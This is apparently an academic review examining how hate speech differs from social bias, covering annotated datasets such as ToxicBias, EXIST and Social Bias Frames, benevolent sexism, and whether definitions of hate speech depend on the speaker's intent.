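Trained annotators labelled a fifth of the ToxicBias comments neutral, so a high identity attack score is an imperfect guide to what they consider biased. That fifth cannot show what share of hate speech is unbiased. ToxicBias also cannot show how much bias lacks hatred, because the filter removed most comments that did not attack an identity, and the annotators ignored favourable bias.

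A better test would label the same texts separately for hate speech and for bias, without using one label to select texts for the other. The Italian dataset described in *Multilingual HateCheck* comes closer to this, since some of its 8,100 tweets have separate labels for hate speech, stereotype, aggressiveness and offensiveness. A count of tweets labelled as hate speech but not as stereotypes would be informative, although agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.38 among crowdworkers and a kappa of 0.45 among experts.

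### Hatred without a stereotype

The invented sentence "I can't stand Norwegians and I hope they all suffer" supports the overlap account better than the comment about Trump does. It attacks a nationality, so it is hate speech under a group-based definition, but it doesn't say what Norwegians are supposed to be like. If bias is a preconceived belief, as Sahoo and colleagues say, the sentence arguably contains no bias.

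Whether the sentence about Norwegians is biased depends on what "bias" includes. Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever (2025), in *A Survey on Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing*, follow sociologists in separating three kinds of bias. Prejudice is a negative attitude or emotion towards another group, a stereotype is a belief about the group's characteristics, and discrimination is behaviour that puts the group at a disadvantage. The sentence expresses prejudice without stating a stereotype, so it is biased if the term covers prejudice as well as stereotypes. Evans and colleagues would count it as abuse.

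Hate speech without a stereotype seems to be uncommon, at least in one dataset. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026) examines 496 hateful messages, each in English, Spanish and Italian. Annotators found an explicit or implicit stereotype in 476 of the English messages, 470 of the Spanish and 453 of the Italian, which leaves between 4% and 9% without one. The messages come from a collection built to pair hate speech with replies, so the proportion could be quite different in ordinary posts. Still, anyone who equates bias with stereotypes has to accept that some hate speech is unbiased.

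In *Quantifying Stereotypes in Language*, Liu (2024) measured how stereotypical sentences are. Annotators picked the most and least stereotypical from four sentences at a time. Liu used their choices to give 2,976 sentences scores between −1 and 1, then trained three language models to predict the scores. On 998 comments from YouTube and Reddit, all three models gave hate speech higher stereotype scores than other comments.

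This supports a close connection between hate speech and stereotypes, but it doesn't show that all hate speech contains stereotypes, because a group of texts can have a higher average score even if some of them contain none. The models may also have reacted partly to the mention of a social group, which is more likely in hate speech than in other comments. However, Liu removed sentences with explicit racial discrimination or serious violence before training, so the models are unlikely to have simply learned to recognise extreme abuse.

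### Favourable stereotypes and benevolent sexism

Favourable stereotypes are the clearest examples of bias without hatred. Evans and colleagues include "Asians are good at math" in their definition of bias, and Cignarella and colleagues add the belief that disabled people are always inspirational. Such remarks assign a fixed trait to everyone in a group, but they are hard to describe as attacks because people can make them out of admiration.

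Some annotation schemes do not count every favourable stereotype as bias. In *Detecting Linguistic Bias in Government Documents Using Large language Models*, de Swart, Den Hengst and Chen (2025) told annotators of Dutch government documents to count a positive prejudice only if it implied a negative one about another group. "Women are more emotionally mature" qualifies because it implies that men are less so. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat instead broaden the category of hate speech. They hold that a stereotype is enough for a text to count as hate speech, which would leave much less bias outside that category.

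Benevolent sexism is a well-studied case, which the psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske distinguished from hostile sexism in 1996. Hostile sexism portrays women as incompetent or manipulative, while benevolent sexism portrays them as pure, caring and in need of men's protection. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that benevolent sexism feels positive to the person who holds it but implies that women are weak and less competent. The two attitudes are positively correlated, so a sentence without hostility is weak evidence that its author holds no hostile views.

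Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament*, looked for hostile and benevolent sexism in parliamentary speeches that mention women's suffrage. Two annotators read a random sample of 300 speeches and found hostile sexism in 28 and benevolent sexism in 54, including 16 that contained both. Of the 66 sexist speeches, 38 contained only benevolent sexism. A detector that flags only hostility could miss more than half of the sexist speeches in this sample.

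Supporters of women's rights also made sexist arguments. Khursheed and colleagues used a language model to classify all 6,531 speeches and found sexism in 54% of those against women's political representation and 21% of those in favour. The sexism in the speeches in favour was overwhelmingly benevolent. The true rates are probably higher, because the model missed roughly half of the sexist speeches the annotators identified in the sample.

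The same study casts doubt on Sahoo and colleagues' suggestion that sentiment can separate bias from hate speech. A sentiment classifier rated 87% of the hostile speeches as negative, but also 77% of the benevolent ones. These figures show that a text's overall sentiment is a poor test of whether it contains hostile bias. Benevolent sexism may not itself be negative in tone, since the classifier was trained on film reviews and a long speech can criticise a bill or an opponent while flattering women.

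Researchers looking for hate speech tend to miss benevolent sexism. *Call me sexist, but* (2020) reports that the sexist tweets in the Waseem-Hovy dataset, collected with keywords for sexism and racism, contained hostile sexism. Other researchers later searched separately for benevolent sexism, using phrases typical of it. Evans and colleagues planned to include these tweets but could retrieve only 2,411 of 7,210, of which 631 were distinct and the rest were retweets. They dropped the benevolent tweets and kept the hostile ones. Their definition of bias includes benevolent beliefs, but their training data lost a main source of such examples about women.

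Even unfavourable stereotypes often lack the features that hate speech classifiers detect. *Social Bias Probing* (2023) reports that one classifier flagged only 974 of 11,349 stereotypes as hateful, about 9%, and concludes that stereotypes and hate speech are different phenomena. The figure probably overstates the difference, because the stereotypes were standardised versions of people's original comments. These versions often left out explicitly hateful terms, and some of the original comments may well have been hateful.

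Liu found a similar pattern in 13,631 texts that other researchers had labelled as sexist or not sexist. Toxicity scores, which measure how offensive or harmful a text seems, did not separate the two groups well. Stereotype scores separated them better, which suggests that many of the sexist texts expressed a stereotype without being openly abusive.

### Misogyny as the meeting point of sexism and hate speech

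*Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (Arcos, Rosso and Gomis-Vicent, 2026) treats misogyny as the overlap between hate speech and sexism. It defines misogyny as hatred or dislike of women, and sexism as prejudice or discrimination based on sex, which can be subtle. A threat against women for being women would be both sexist and hateful. The compliment about Anna's natural talent for nursing would be only sexist, and the call to beat Muslims would be only hateful.

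This arrangement is compatible with both accounts. Hate speech extends beyond sexism because people also hate groups defined by religion, race and other characteristics. But social bias covers those characteristics too, so this does not show that hate speech extends beyond social bias.

The memes that Arcos and colleagues studied suggest that open hatred is a small part of sexism. A majority of annotators labelled 2,003 of these memes, which come from EXIST, as sexist. Only 51 of those have "misogyny and non-sexual violence" as their majority category, far fewer than have stereotyping or objectification. The figure is rough, because annotators tied on the category of 338 sexist memes and agreed very little about this category (kappa 0.10). Objectifying memes can also express contempt for women. Other datasets use "misogyny" more broadly. In the AMI dataset, for example, it includes stereotypes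 of women, so a dataset's name doesn't reliably show whether its positive examples are hate speech.

### Bias in official documents

Government documents are a different test case because they usually contain no insults. De Swart and colleagues assume that any bias in their dataset of such documents is unintentional. They searched papers from the Dutch House of Representatives for terms associated with bias, and experts on discrimination and racism labelled 3,747 of the resulting sentences. The experts judged 948 of these (25%) to be biased, though this share depends on the search terms.

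A sentence could count as biased if it contained a term the guidelines prohibited, such as "the handicapped", or if it showed stereotyping, exclusion, prejudice or an imbalance of power towards a group. De Swart and colleagues give the example "2022 showed a large influx of refugees." They consider "influx" harmless when it refers to shipping containers. The sentence about refugees expresses no hatred, and its author may have thought it purely factual.

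Some examples of bias are less mild, such as the claim that Islam has declared war on the Netherlands, which many people would call hostile. Agreement among the three experienced annotators was also low, with a kappa of 0.35, so some of the 948 labels are open to dispute. The annotators disagreed, for example, about whether "parents" excludes other caregivers. But even if such marginal cases are set aside, the dataset shows that bias can occur without hatred.

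De Swart and colleagues side with the inclusion account and call hate speech detection a subtask of bias detection, adding that hate speech is typically intentional while bias need not be. Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The "10th Juror"*, use the same dataset and describe bias in official writing as a matter of naming, framing and unstated assumptions. They note that a polite sentence can still suggest that a group is untrustworthy, incompetent or a burden. Such bias is also easy to flag by mistake. When they gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro only an instruction, it wrongly flagged 15.2% of the unbiased sentences. They reduced this to 2.5% by giving the model relevant law and guidance and having it review each sentence from the standpoint of several groups.

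## Whether hate speech depends on what the speaker meant

De Swart and colleagues remark that hate speech is typically intentional, while bias need not be, which suggests another way to tell them apart. The job advert is biased even if the manager behind it never noticed the word "his", but it is hard to imagine someone calling for a beating by accident. If hate speech is always intentional, a hate speech detector must identify intent, which a bias detector can ignore.

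Some researchers include the speaker's purpose in their definition of hate speech, while others define it by what a text says about a group and what the text is likely to cause.

### Definitions that mention a purpose

*Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the Davidson dataset, defines hate speech as language that expresses hatred of a group or "is intended to be derogatory, to humiliate, or to insult" its members. *The Unappreciated Role of Intent in Algorithmic Moderation of Social Media Content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2024) quotes a similar definition from the Gab Hate Corpus, a collection of posts from the social network Gab. That definition covers "language that intends to attack the dignity of a group of people" by inciting violence or hatred.

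de Gibert, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum*, set three conditions. A sentence is hate speech only if it is a deliberate attack, if it targets a specific group, and if aspects of the group's identity motivate it. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, arrive at something similar by classification. They describe abusive language as having a strong element of intention, and they count hate speech as abusive language.

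Some definitions also refer to motive. *Detecting Abusive Albanian* (2021) lists among the most common definitions one from Cohen-Almagor, which describes hate speech as "bias-motivated, hostile, malicious". Motive is the reason for an act, and intention is what the person means to do. Someone paid to post insults about refugees might intend to humiliate them without hating them.

One argument for including intent is that people use the same words to do different things. Davidson and colleagues mention people who quote rap lyrics, teenagers who use homophobic slurs while playing video games, and African Americans who use a form of a racial slur in everyday conversation. All the tweets in their sample contained a term from Hatebase, a list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. Yet a majority of annotators labelled only 5% of the tweets hate speech and 76%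 merely offensive. Davidson and colleagues warn that researchers who merge the two categories wrongly treat many people as hate speakers.

One sentence from Stormfront, the white nationalist forum that de Gibert and colleagues studied, uses a homophobic slur for two Black men holding hands. The researchers label it "not hate" when it stands alone because nothing in it proves a deliberate attack, though they accept that it is probably offensive. The writer's next two sentences celebrate that the men will not have children together, and the researchers count all three sentences together as hate speech. Their annotators could ask to see earlier posts in the discussion, and did so for 23% of the sentences they labelled hateful but only 8% of the others.

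Intent matters less in these datasets than the definitions suggest. Davidson and colleagues count a tweet as hate speech if it expresses hatred or is intended to insult, so a tweet that expresses hatred qualifies whether or not its author meant to insult anyone. Their annotators also tended to treat racist and homophobic slurs as hateful but sexist ones as only offensive, a difference that intent can't easily explain.

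De Gibert and colleagues seem to infer intent from content. One of their examples of hate speech calls Arabs crude. They explain that it attacks a group because of its origin and conclude that it meets all three conditions, but they give no separate evidence that the attack was deliberate. They also say that requiring a deliberate attack reflects a pattern in earlier work. But one of the definitions they cite for this, published by John Nockleby in 2000, covers "any communication that disparages" a group because of a characteristic such as race or religion, and includes no condition about the speaker's purpose.

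### Purpose and knowledge

Wang, Koneru and colleagues explain that courts often look for one of two kinds of intent. *Purpose* is a conscious desire to do something or bring about a result. *Knowledge* means being aware that a result is likely and not caring whether it happens.

Suppose a man posts a joke claiming that the Roma in his town steal children. His purpose is to amuse his friends, not to cause violence. But he may know that people in the town have already attacked Roma families because of this rumour, and post the joke without caring. The three dataset definitions above do not specify whether such knowledge would be enough to make the post hate speech.

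A definition also has to state what the speaker must intend. The man certainly intended to post the joke, and perhaps to mock Roma people, but not to start a riot. Someone who posts on Stormfront may be trying to impress other members and not expect the people insulted in the post to read it. Such a post might not qualify as hate speech if the definition requires an intention to humiliate its targets, but it does if the definition only requires an intention to express contempt for them.

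Several people can be responsible for one text, and their intentions can differ. Wang, Koneru and colleagues distinguish the person who creates a text from those who post, share or promote it. A comedian might write a racist slogan as satire, a racist might repost it in earnest, and a campaigner might repost it as an example of racism. Because the words are the same each time, the three posts can't be labelled differently in a dataset that stores only the words.

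The main reason to require intent, despite these difficulties, is fairness to the speaker. People generally blame deliberate harm more than accidental harm, and a conviction for hate speech can lead to a large fine or prison. Wang, Koneru and colleagues point out that requiring intent narrows the range of content that can be removed, and that action against intentional harm is easier to justify.

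Fairness is a good reason to consider intent before punishing someone, but a weaker reason to make intent part of the definition of hate speech. A platform could hide a post that threatens Muslims without deciding whether its author was joking, and investigate the author's intent only before closing the account. Hiding a post still restricts someone's speech, so fairness still matters, but the author has much less at stake.

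### Definitions based on content and likely effect

One argument against defining hate speech by intent is that intent is a person's state of mind, not a feature of content, as Wang, Koneru and colleagues themselves point out. Another is that harm doesn't depend on intent. A Muslim family that reads a call to beat the town's Muslims has reason to be afraid whether or not the writer was serious, and a reader can act on a call that the writer meant as a joke.

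The United Nations' 2019 Strategy and Plan of Action on Hate Speech defines hate speech as communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or another part of their identity. The definition does not mention what the speaker intended.

Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, drew on law and social science to work out what a definition should specify. They do not propose one definition for every use, since a platform that wants pleasant conversation needs a broader one than a system that looks for crimes. They propose five criteria for researchers to settle:

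1. **Target groups.** Researchers list the groups they want to cover. A system designed around Belgian law would include groups defined by language, but one designed around Dutch law would not.
2. **Dominance.** They decide whether attacks on a dominant group count, do not count, or count only in severe cases such as calls for violence.
3. **Perpetrator.** They decide whether it matters who is speaking, for example whether the speaker belongs to the group or holds a powerful position.
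4. **Type of reference.** The text must link the abuse to a group through a stereotype, a group characteristic or a slur. "They should lock you up!" is not hate speech, even if the person addressed belongs to a target group. With a slur for that group added, it is.
5. **Potential consequences.** Incitement to violence or hatred counts as standard. Researchers can add incitement to discrimination, or insults to a group.

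Intent matters only in the third criterion. Khurana and colleagues would count a slur as hate speech if the speaker used it to justify the insult, but not if a member of the insulted group reclaimed it to reject the insult. However, they set no standard rule about speakers, because researchers often have only the text. None of the definitions they examined, which came from 20 English datasets, considered the speaker's characteristics.

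The fifth criterion is about risk. Khurana and colleagues explain that even criminal law does not require proof of an actual effect, but the words must be liable to incite hatred, violence or discrimination, or to insult. An annotator would ask whether the joke about Roma could stir up hatred, and would not need to decide what the man wanted.

Annotators can't fully judge a remark's likely effects from the text alone either. Khurana and colleagues discuss a remark that female comedians aren't funny. It may be fairly harmless from someone with few followers, but it can damage women's careers if it comes from an influential critic or the president of a comedians' union. An annotator who sees only the sentence doesn't know its audience or its author's motives. Annotators therefore still need context when they apply the five criteria, but they can judge what the words could do to a typical reader,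 which is easier than deciding what an unknown author meant.

There is also a position between requiring intent and disregarding it. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, broke 20 definitions down into 14 elements, such as the target, the attributes under attack and the possible consequences. The speaker's intent is not one of the 14, but the basic definition they built from the most common elements describes hate speech as content that "conveys malevolent intentions" towards a group or individual because of characteristics attributed to the group.

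A text can convey malice that its author does not feel, as deadpan satire sometimes does. On this reading, annotators judge the intention a reader would infer from the words, so the definition is closer to a content-based one than it first appears. Annotators using purpose-based definitions may often do the same, which would explain how de Gibert and colleagues could judge from its wording that the remark about Arabs was deliberate.

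### Laws and platform rules

International texts tend to leave intent out when they describe hate speech but require it when they call on states to punish people, as the UN Strategy and three other documents show. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that promotes human rights, adopted a recommendation on hate speech in 2022. The Rabat Plan of Action, which experts drew up in 2012 in a process led by the UN human rights office, gives guidance on when incitement should be a crime. The European Union's 2008 Framework Decision on racism and xenophobia requires member states to criminalise certain acts.

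| Text | What it covers | Role of intent |
|---|---|---|
| UN Strategy | Attacks and pejorative or discriminatory language about people because of their identity | Not mentioned in the definition |
| Council of Europe recommendation | Expression that incites, promotes, spreads or justifies violence, hatred or discrimination, or that denigrates people because of personal characteristics | Not in the definition, but one factor in judging how severe a case is |
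| Rabat Plan | Incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence that is serious enough to be a crime | Required |
| EU Framework Decision | Public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin | Required |

The Rabat Plan lists intent as one of six factors, along with context, the speaker's standing, the content and form of the speech, its reach, and the likelihood of harm. It states that negligence and recklessness are not enough. That could exclude the man who joked about Roma, because being aware of a danger and not caring is close to what many lawyers call recklessness. The plan requires a reasonable probability of harm, but the harm need not have happened. Criminal law therefore combines the two approaches by considering both the speaker's state of mind and the probable effect.

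National laws vary more. Korre, Muti and colleagues (2024), in *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions*, collected 493 definitions from laws, platforms, research papers, dictionaries and Wikipedia, and recorded the target, intention and act that each one mentions. Their case study was a dataset of Levantine Arabic whose creators had used Nockleby's definition. They compared that definition with the laws of Syria, Jordan and Israel, and found that all of them differed on intention and act. Annotators who follow Nockleby's definition may therefore label posts differently from someone who applies the law of the country where the post's author lives. More than half of the research papers they examined also took definitions from other papers, laws or platform policies.

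Platform rules seem at first to favour intent. In the published version of their survey, *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (2025), Wang, Koneru and colleagues say that most platform policies and legal definitions make abuse depend on someone's state of mind. But the rules they quote, which they mostly consulted in May 2024, give intent a smaller role:

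- X's rules described "hateful entities" as those that have "systematically and intentionally" supported hateful conduct. This is a test for organisations and other actors, not for single posts.
- TikTok described hate speech as content that "intends to or does attack" people because of protected attributes. Under this wording an attack qualifies without proof of intent.
- Instagram prohibited attacks based on characteristics such as race or sex, but said it might allow hate speech that a user shared to challenge it or raise awareness, and asked such users to make their intent clear. Intent here is a possible excuse for a post that would otherwise break the rules.
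- Facebook's parent company, now Meta, said that context can indicate intent, which "can come into play" when someone reports a post as hate speech.

None of these passages requires proof of intent to treat an individual post as hate speech. Wang, Caines and Hutchings note that Meta and X have both changed their policies on transphobic hate speech, so a dataset labelled according to a platform's rules can become outdated even if its posts stay the same.

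### How often definitions mention intent

Two surveys have counted references to intent in datasets. In one, Wang, Caines and Hutchings examined the definitions reported for 135 datasets. They report that 60% of the definitions specify the basis for hate, such as a group identity, 47% divide hate speech into subcategories, and 36% refer to intent. The last two figures appear to be swapped. Of the 111 datasets with definitions, their appendix table lists 52 (47%) as referring to intent and 40 (36%) as using subcategories. The table's column headings are probably correct, because it lists de Gibert and colleagues' "deliberate attack" under intent.

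Wang, Koneru and colleagues reviewed 42 English datasets and found that the annotation instructions or definitions for 20 of them (48%) mention intent. After the correction, the two surveys' results look almost identical, but this is largely a coincidence because the surveys counted different things.

The first survey examined only definitions, in datasets covering 36 languages, and excluded datasets without a definition from its percentages. Including them lowers the share that refers to intent to 39%. The second survey covered only English social media data and looked for intent anywhere in the instructions. Wang, Caines and Hutchings counted phrases about inciting violence, harassment or insult as references to intent, while Wang, Koneru and colleagues looked for "intent", "intention" and similar words.

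Both surveys record whether 27 of the same datasets refer to intent, and they disagree about 12. Each survey counts six datasets as referring to intent that the other does not, so the disagreements cancel out in the totals. One of the 12 is a collection by Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz, who labelled tweets as hate speech if they target, threaten or incite violence against people because of an identifying trait. Wang, Caines and Hutchings count this as a reference to intent, presumably because inciting violence sounds purposeful. Wang, Koneru and colleagues do not, presumably because the definition contains no word for intention.

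Khurana and colleagues instead classify similar phrases as consequences. They list insult, violence and hatred as effects named in the definition of Davidson and colleagues, whereas Wang, Koneru and colleagues count the same definition as one that mentions intent. Both readings are reasonable because "intended to insult" describes both a purpose and an effect, so no count can cleanly divide the field's definitions into those based on intent and those based on effect.

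Both surveys covered more than hate speech. Wang, Koneru and colleagues also searched for abuse, offensive language and cyberbullying (*Inclusion criteria and PRISMA diagram appendix*, 2025). Sorting their 42 datasets by stated subject changes the results considerably.

| Stated subject | Datasets | Mention intent | Mention intent and give annotators context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 22 | 5 | 0 |
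| Cyberbullying | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Other, including harassment, sexism and offensive language | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| **Total** | **42** | **20** | **8** |

Only 5 of the 22 hate speech datasets (23%) mention intent, compared with 5 of the 6 on cyberbullying. This fits the published survey's working definitions, which describe cyberbullying as something people do "intentionally" but hate speech simply as speech that attacks or discriminates against people because of their attributes. The groups are small, and the papers may not reproduce everything annotators were told. Still, the overall figure of 48% overstates how often English hate speech datasets mention intent.

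"Context" in the table means the surrounding conversation, or information such as the user's profile or an attached image. In all five hate speech datasets that mention intent, annotators saw only the post, without any of this context, so they probably judged the author's apparent intention rather than the actual one.

### Deliberate bias and habitual hatred

Even knowing exactly what a speaker meant would not separate bias from hate speech, because either can be deliberate or unintended. For example, a government that wants women to leave paid work might put up posters praising mothers as the nation's greatest treasure. The posters would be deliberate benevolent sexism, but not hate speech under most of the definitions above. The job advert is also gender bias, although its "his" may be accidental.

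Wang, Caines and Hutchings use the sociologist Max Weber's four types of action to describe why people produce hate speech. Some people use it strategically, for example to win votes. Others express a sincere belief, react in anger, or follow custom, as with casual misogyny in communities where it is normal. Only the strategic type requires a calculated aim, though someone expressing a belief normally means what they say.

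The customary type is the hardest for purpose-based definitions. A man may call every woman he works with by a degrading sexual slur because everybody in his workshop does, without wishing to humiliate anyone. Khurana and colleagues' criteria could cover his remarks if the researchers chose to include insults to a group, since the slur refers to women and is liable to insult them. Under Davidson and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on whether habitual contempt counts as expressing hatred, because the clause about intention does not clearly apply. This example will not persuade someone who believes that hate speech must be purposeful, since they would call the slur offensive language. It does show that their definition would leave out habitual abuse of women, which a gender bias detector would still need to find.

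Strategic hatred creates the opposite problem, because people who plan it can avoid obvious insults. Wang, Caines and Hutchings give the example of antisemitic conspiracy theories, which often use coded claims about global control instead of slurs. Someone who knows the author's other posts may recognize the purpose, but the sentence on its own looks like a strange opinion about banking.

Intent is more useful for distinguishing an attack from a quotation, a reclaimed slur or a protest. Davidson and colleagues found that their classifier gave a high hate speech score to a tweet that used a homophobic slur to criticise someone else's racism. They also found a tweet labelled as hate speech whose author was objecting to "redskins" as the name of a sports team, probably because annotators had skimmed it and reacted to the word. Knowing the author's purpose is enough to correct the label on the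 second tweet, but not to decide how to label the first, because its author meant to oppose racism but still used a slur against gay people.

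## Whether intent can be read from a text

If hate speech requires an intention to attack, the people who label posts must be able to tell what an author meant, usually from the post alone. The researchers who built the datasets discussed below did not ask the posts' authors about their intentions. The intent labels record what readers thought an author meant, so a program that predicts the labels well has learned to predict readers' impressions.

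### Separate labels for offence and intent

In *Social Bias Frames*, Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) asked annotators about offence and intent separately. They defined offensiveness as a post's overall rudeness, disrespect or toxicity, and intent to offend as the author's perceived motivation. Three annotators from the United States or Canada judged each of 44,671 posts. Annotators who thought a post might be offensive also said whether it targeted a group and, if so, named the group and wrote out the stereotype the post implied. For example, the remark "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" implies that women are less qualified.

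Annotators agreed about intent almost as well as about offensiveness. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46 for intent and 0.51 for offensiveness, and raw agreement was 75% and 76% respectively. Positive answers made up 43.4% of the total for intent and 44.8% for offensiveness.

People may be able to read intent from a post about as well as they can judge its rudeness. Or the annotators may not have judged intent separately, but decided that a post was offensive and assumed its author meant it to be. The similar totals don't show which is true, because the two labels could have been applied to entirely different posts. Sap and colleagues do not report how strongly the labels are correlated, but three details of the study suggest that annotators often inferred one from the other.

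- **The wording of the question.** It asked whether the post was meant to be offensive or disrespectful to anyone, and gave offensive jokes, insults, personal attacks and profanity as examples. These are features of the text, so the question invited annotators to infer intent from content.
- **The choice of posts.** About 58% came from joke forums that set out to offend or from hate communities such as Stormfront, where offence and intent usually coincide. Only 2,011 posts came from a collection of microaggressions, which are subtle slights that people often commit without meaning to.
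- **The performance of classifiers.** A program based on the language model GPT-2 reached an F1 of 0.79 on both labels in the final test, which is what one would expect if the same words predict both.

Annotators sometimes separated offence from intent. Sap and colleagues print eight labelled posts, and the answers on offence and intent match in seven. The exception, a complaint that Korean artists' names are impossible to pronounce, is labelled "offensive" and "not intended to offend". Eight chosen examples can't show how common such cases are.

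The individual annotators' answers would allow a better test. It would compare how well one annotator's answers about offence and about intent each predict a second annotator's answers about intent. If both predict equally well, the question about intent adds little. If the answers about intent predict better, annotators are picking up something beyond offensiveness.

Annotators could answer the intent question with "yes, definitely", "yes, probably", "no, probably not" or "no, definitely not". To train their classifiers, Sap and colleagues merged the first two into "yes" and the last two into "no", so the classifiers cannot distinguish a confident judgement about an author's intent from a tentative one.

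### Direct, reported and judgemental sexism

EXIST, the yearly competition on identifying sexism, asks a different question about intent. Annotators don't decide whether the author meant to offend. They decide what the author was doing with the sexist content, and Plaza and colleagues define three possibilities for tweets:

- **Direct:** the author writes something sexist or encourages sexism. In one example, a tweet says that a woman needs only love and a full fridge, which a man can give her in return for her services.
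- **Reported:** the author shares a sexist situation that she or another woman has experienced. In the example, a woman dozing on the underground wakes to find the hand of the man beside her on her leg.
- **Judgemental:** the author condemns sexist situations or behaviour. The example observes that, as usual, it was the woman who gave up her job for the family.

The last example depends on tone. "As usual" sounds like a complaint, but someone who thinks women should stay at home could write nearly the same sentence with approval.

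For memes and videos, the organisers use only two intent labels, "direct" and "judgemental". A meme that reports harassment without commenting on it therefore has no obvious label.

Researchers who use the meme data describe "judgemental" in conflicting ways. According to the official page for EXIST 2026, a judgemental meme describes sexism with the aim of condemning it. *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026* (Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues, 2026) gives essentially the same definition. But *BioSentinel at EXIST 2026* (Munisamy, Raguveer and Kuila, 2026) describes the class as "implicit or ironic sexist intent", which is close to the opposite because it means the meme's creator is being sexist rather than opposing sexism. Arcos and colleagues use a third version, "portrays or condemns", which would also cover a meme that shows sexism without criticising it.

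The official definition takes precedence because the organisers ran the annotation. The mistake probably had little effect on Munisamy and colleagues' program, which was trained on the organisers' labels, not the description. But it affects how they explain their results. They attribute the program's trouble with this class partly to the subtlety of ironic sexism, although many of the memes it missed were presumably criticisms of sexism.

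Annotators also found intention hard to judge. Six people labelled each meme, and Arcos and colleagues report a kappa of 0.282 for whether a meme was sexist and about 0.19 for its intention. Some of the disagreement about intention may come from disagreement about sexism, since an annotator who sees nothing sexist in a meme has no sexist intention to label. Of the 2,003 training memes that a majority called sexist, annotators most often chose "direct" as the intention for 1,306 and "judgemental" for 405. The other 292 were ties.

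These figures are lower than the alpha of 0.46 for intent in *Social Bias Frames*, but the two studies are not directly comparable. Memes combine words with images, the answer options differed, and the posts in *Social Bias Frames* came largely from places where hostility was easy to recognise. Arcos and colleagues also note that humour gives the makers of sexist memes "plausible deniability", because they can say they were joking.

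Arcos and colleagues recorded readers' eye movements, heart rate and brain activity as they looked at the memes. On average, people took 13.7 seconds to respond to a non-sexist meme, 15.8 seconds for a direct one and 17.6 seconds for a judgemental one. Judgemental memes may take longer because they are harder to interpret or because they contain more text. Fasulo and colleagues then checked whether the brain recordings differed by intention. The difference was statistically significant but negligible in size, and none of the 80 individual measurements was significant on its own. The recordings measure readers' reactions, so even a large difference would not have shown what a meme's author intended.

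### A sexist remark quoted in order to condemn it

When a post quotes an insult, its label can depend heavily on how a scheme treats intent. In this invented example, the writer repeats an insult to women but plainly rejects it: "My uncle says women are too stupid to vote. He should be ashamed of himself." Four schemes would probably label the post as follows.

| Scheme | Likely label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
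| EXIST | Sexist, with judgemental intention | The "sexist" class includes criticism of sexism |
| ToxicBias | Biased | Repeating a prejudiced claim counts as being as harmful as making it |
| HateCheck | Not hateful | The post quotes hate in order to denounce it |
| *Social Bias Frames* | Possibly offensive, possibly with intent to offend | The question covers offence to anyone, including the uncle |

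In HateCheck, the English set of tests on which *Multilingual HateCheck* is based, the label depends on who is attacking whom. A post that repeats an uncle's insult to women in order to criticise him is not hate speech, because its author attacks only the uncle. Under the ToxicBias rule, the label depends instead on what a reader is exposed to, so the insult counts whatever the author thinks of it.

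*Social Bias Frames* gives the most confusing result because its intent label doesn't identify the person the post's author meant to offend. An annotator could reasonably answer that the author meant to be disrespectful, since the post says that the uncle should be ashamed, and might then name women as the targeted group and "women are stupid" as the stereotype. Together, these answers would look like evidence of a deliberate attack on women.

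A classifier trained on EXIST's yes-or-no label would learn to flag the post about the uncle, and a test such as HateCheck would count that as an error. A researcher can avoid this by counting only posts labeled "direct" as sexist. This would change the label of 405 (about 24%) of the 1,711 training memes with a clear majority for one intention. However, annotators agreed even less on intention than on whether a meme was sexist. Researchers cannot make the same correction with ToxicBias, because it has no label that separates quoted bias from the commenter's own.

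The post about the uncle is an easy case because its second sentence states the author's attitude. If the second sentence were "He has a point", EXIST would presumably label the post as direct sexism. With no second sentence, the author might be complaining, agreeing, joking or reporting what the uncle said, and an annotator would have to guess. Authors often say what they think, so intent can be read from some texts. But a definition based on intent matters most in disputed cases, where the author has often left it unstated.

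### How well programs predict intention

In the 2025 competition, programs identified sexism better than they identified intention. The official measure, ICM, gives more credit for correctly assigning rare labels, and penalises confusing sexist with non-sexist content more than confusing two intentions. In the normalised version, a program scores 1 if all its labels match the gold labels. The table shows Plaza and colleagues' best normalised scores for hard labels, and the score for always giving the most common answer to the intention question.

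| Material | Best score for sexist or not | Best score for intention | Always giving the most common intention label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Memes | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| TikTok videos | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

The best programs scored far above the simple baseline, so they clearly learned something about intention. But the intention task includes "not sexist" as an answer, so some of this success comes from recognising harmless posts. Programs also lose points for failing to detect a sexist tweet at all, whatever its intention. The scores therefore don't separately measure how well programs tell an attack from a criticism.

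The gold labels are also somewhat uncertain. For tweets and memes, the organisers assign an intention if at least three of the six annotators choose it, so half can disagree with the official answer. When programs had to predict how annotators' answers were divided, the best scores were lower, at 0.46 for tweets, 0.33 for memes and 0.37 for videos.

Large language models did well in several of these contests. One team gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 the words and images of memes, and frames from videos. The team came first for intention on both memes and videos, with a macro F1 of 0.56 on each. On tweets, the winner trained Meta's Llama 3.1 on the competition's data and reached 0.57.

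Training on the competition's labels seems to help. One team's classifier trained on them did better on most measures than two language models that were not. The team's three entries for intention in tweets scored 0.55, 0.35 and 0.32 on normalised ICM. As in Šuppa and Kopčan's tests, some of the gap may come from labelling conventions the language models were not trained on, rather than a failure to identify authors' intentions.

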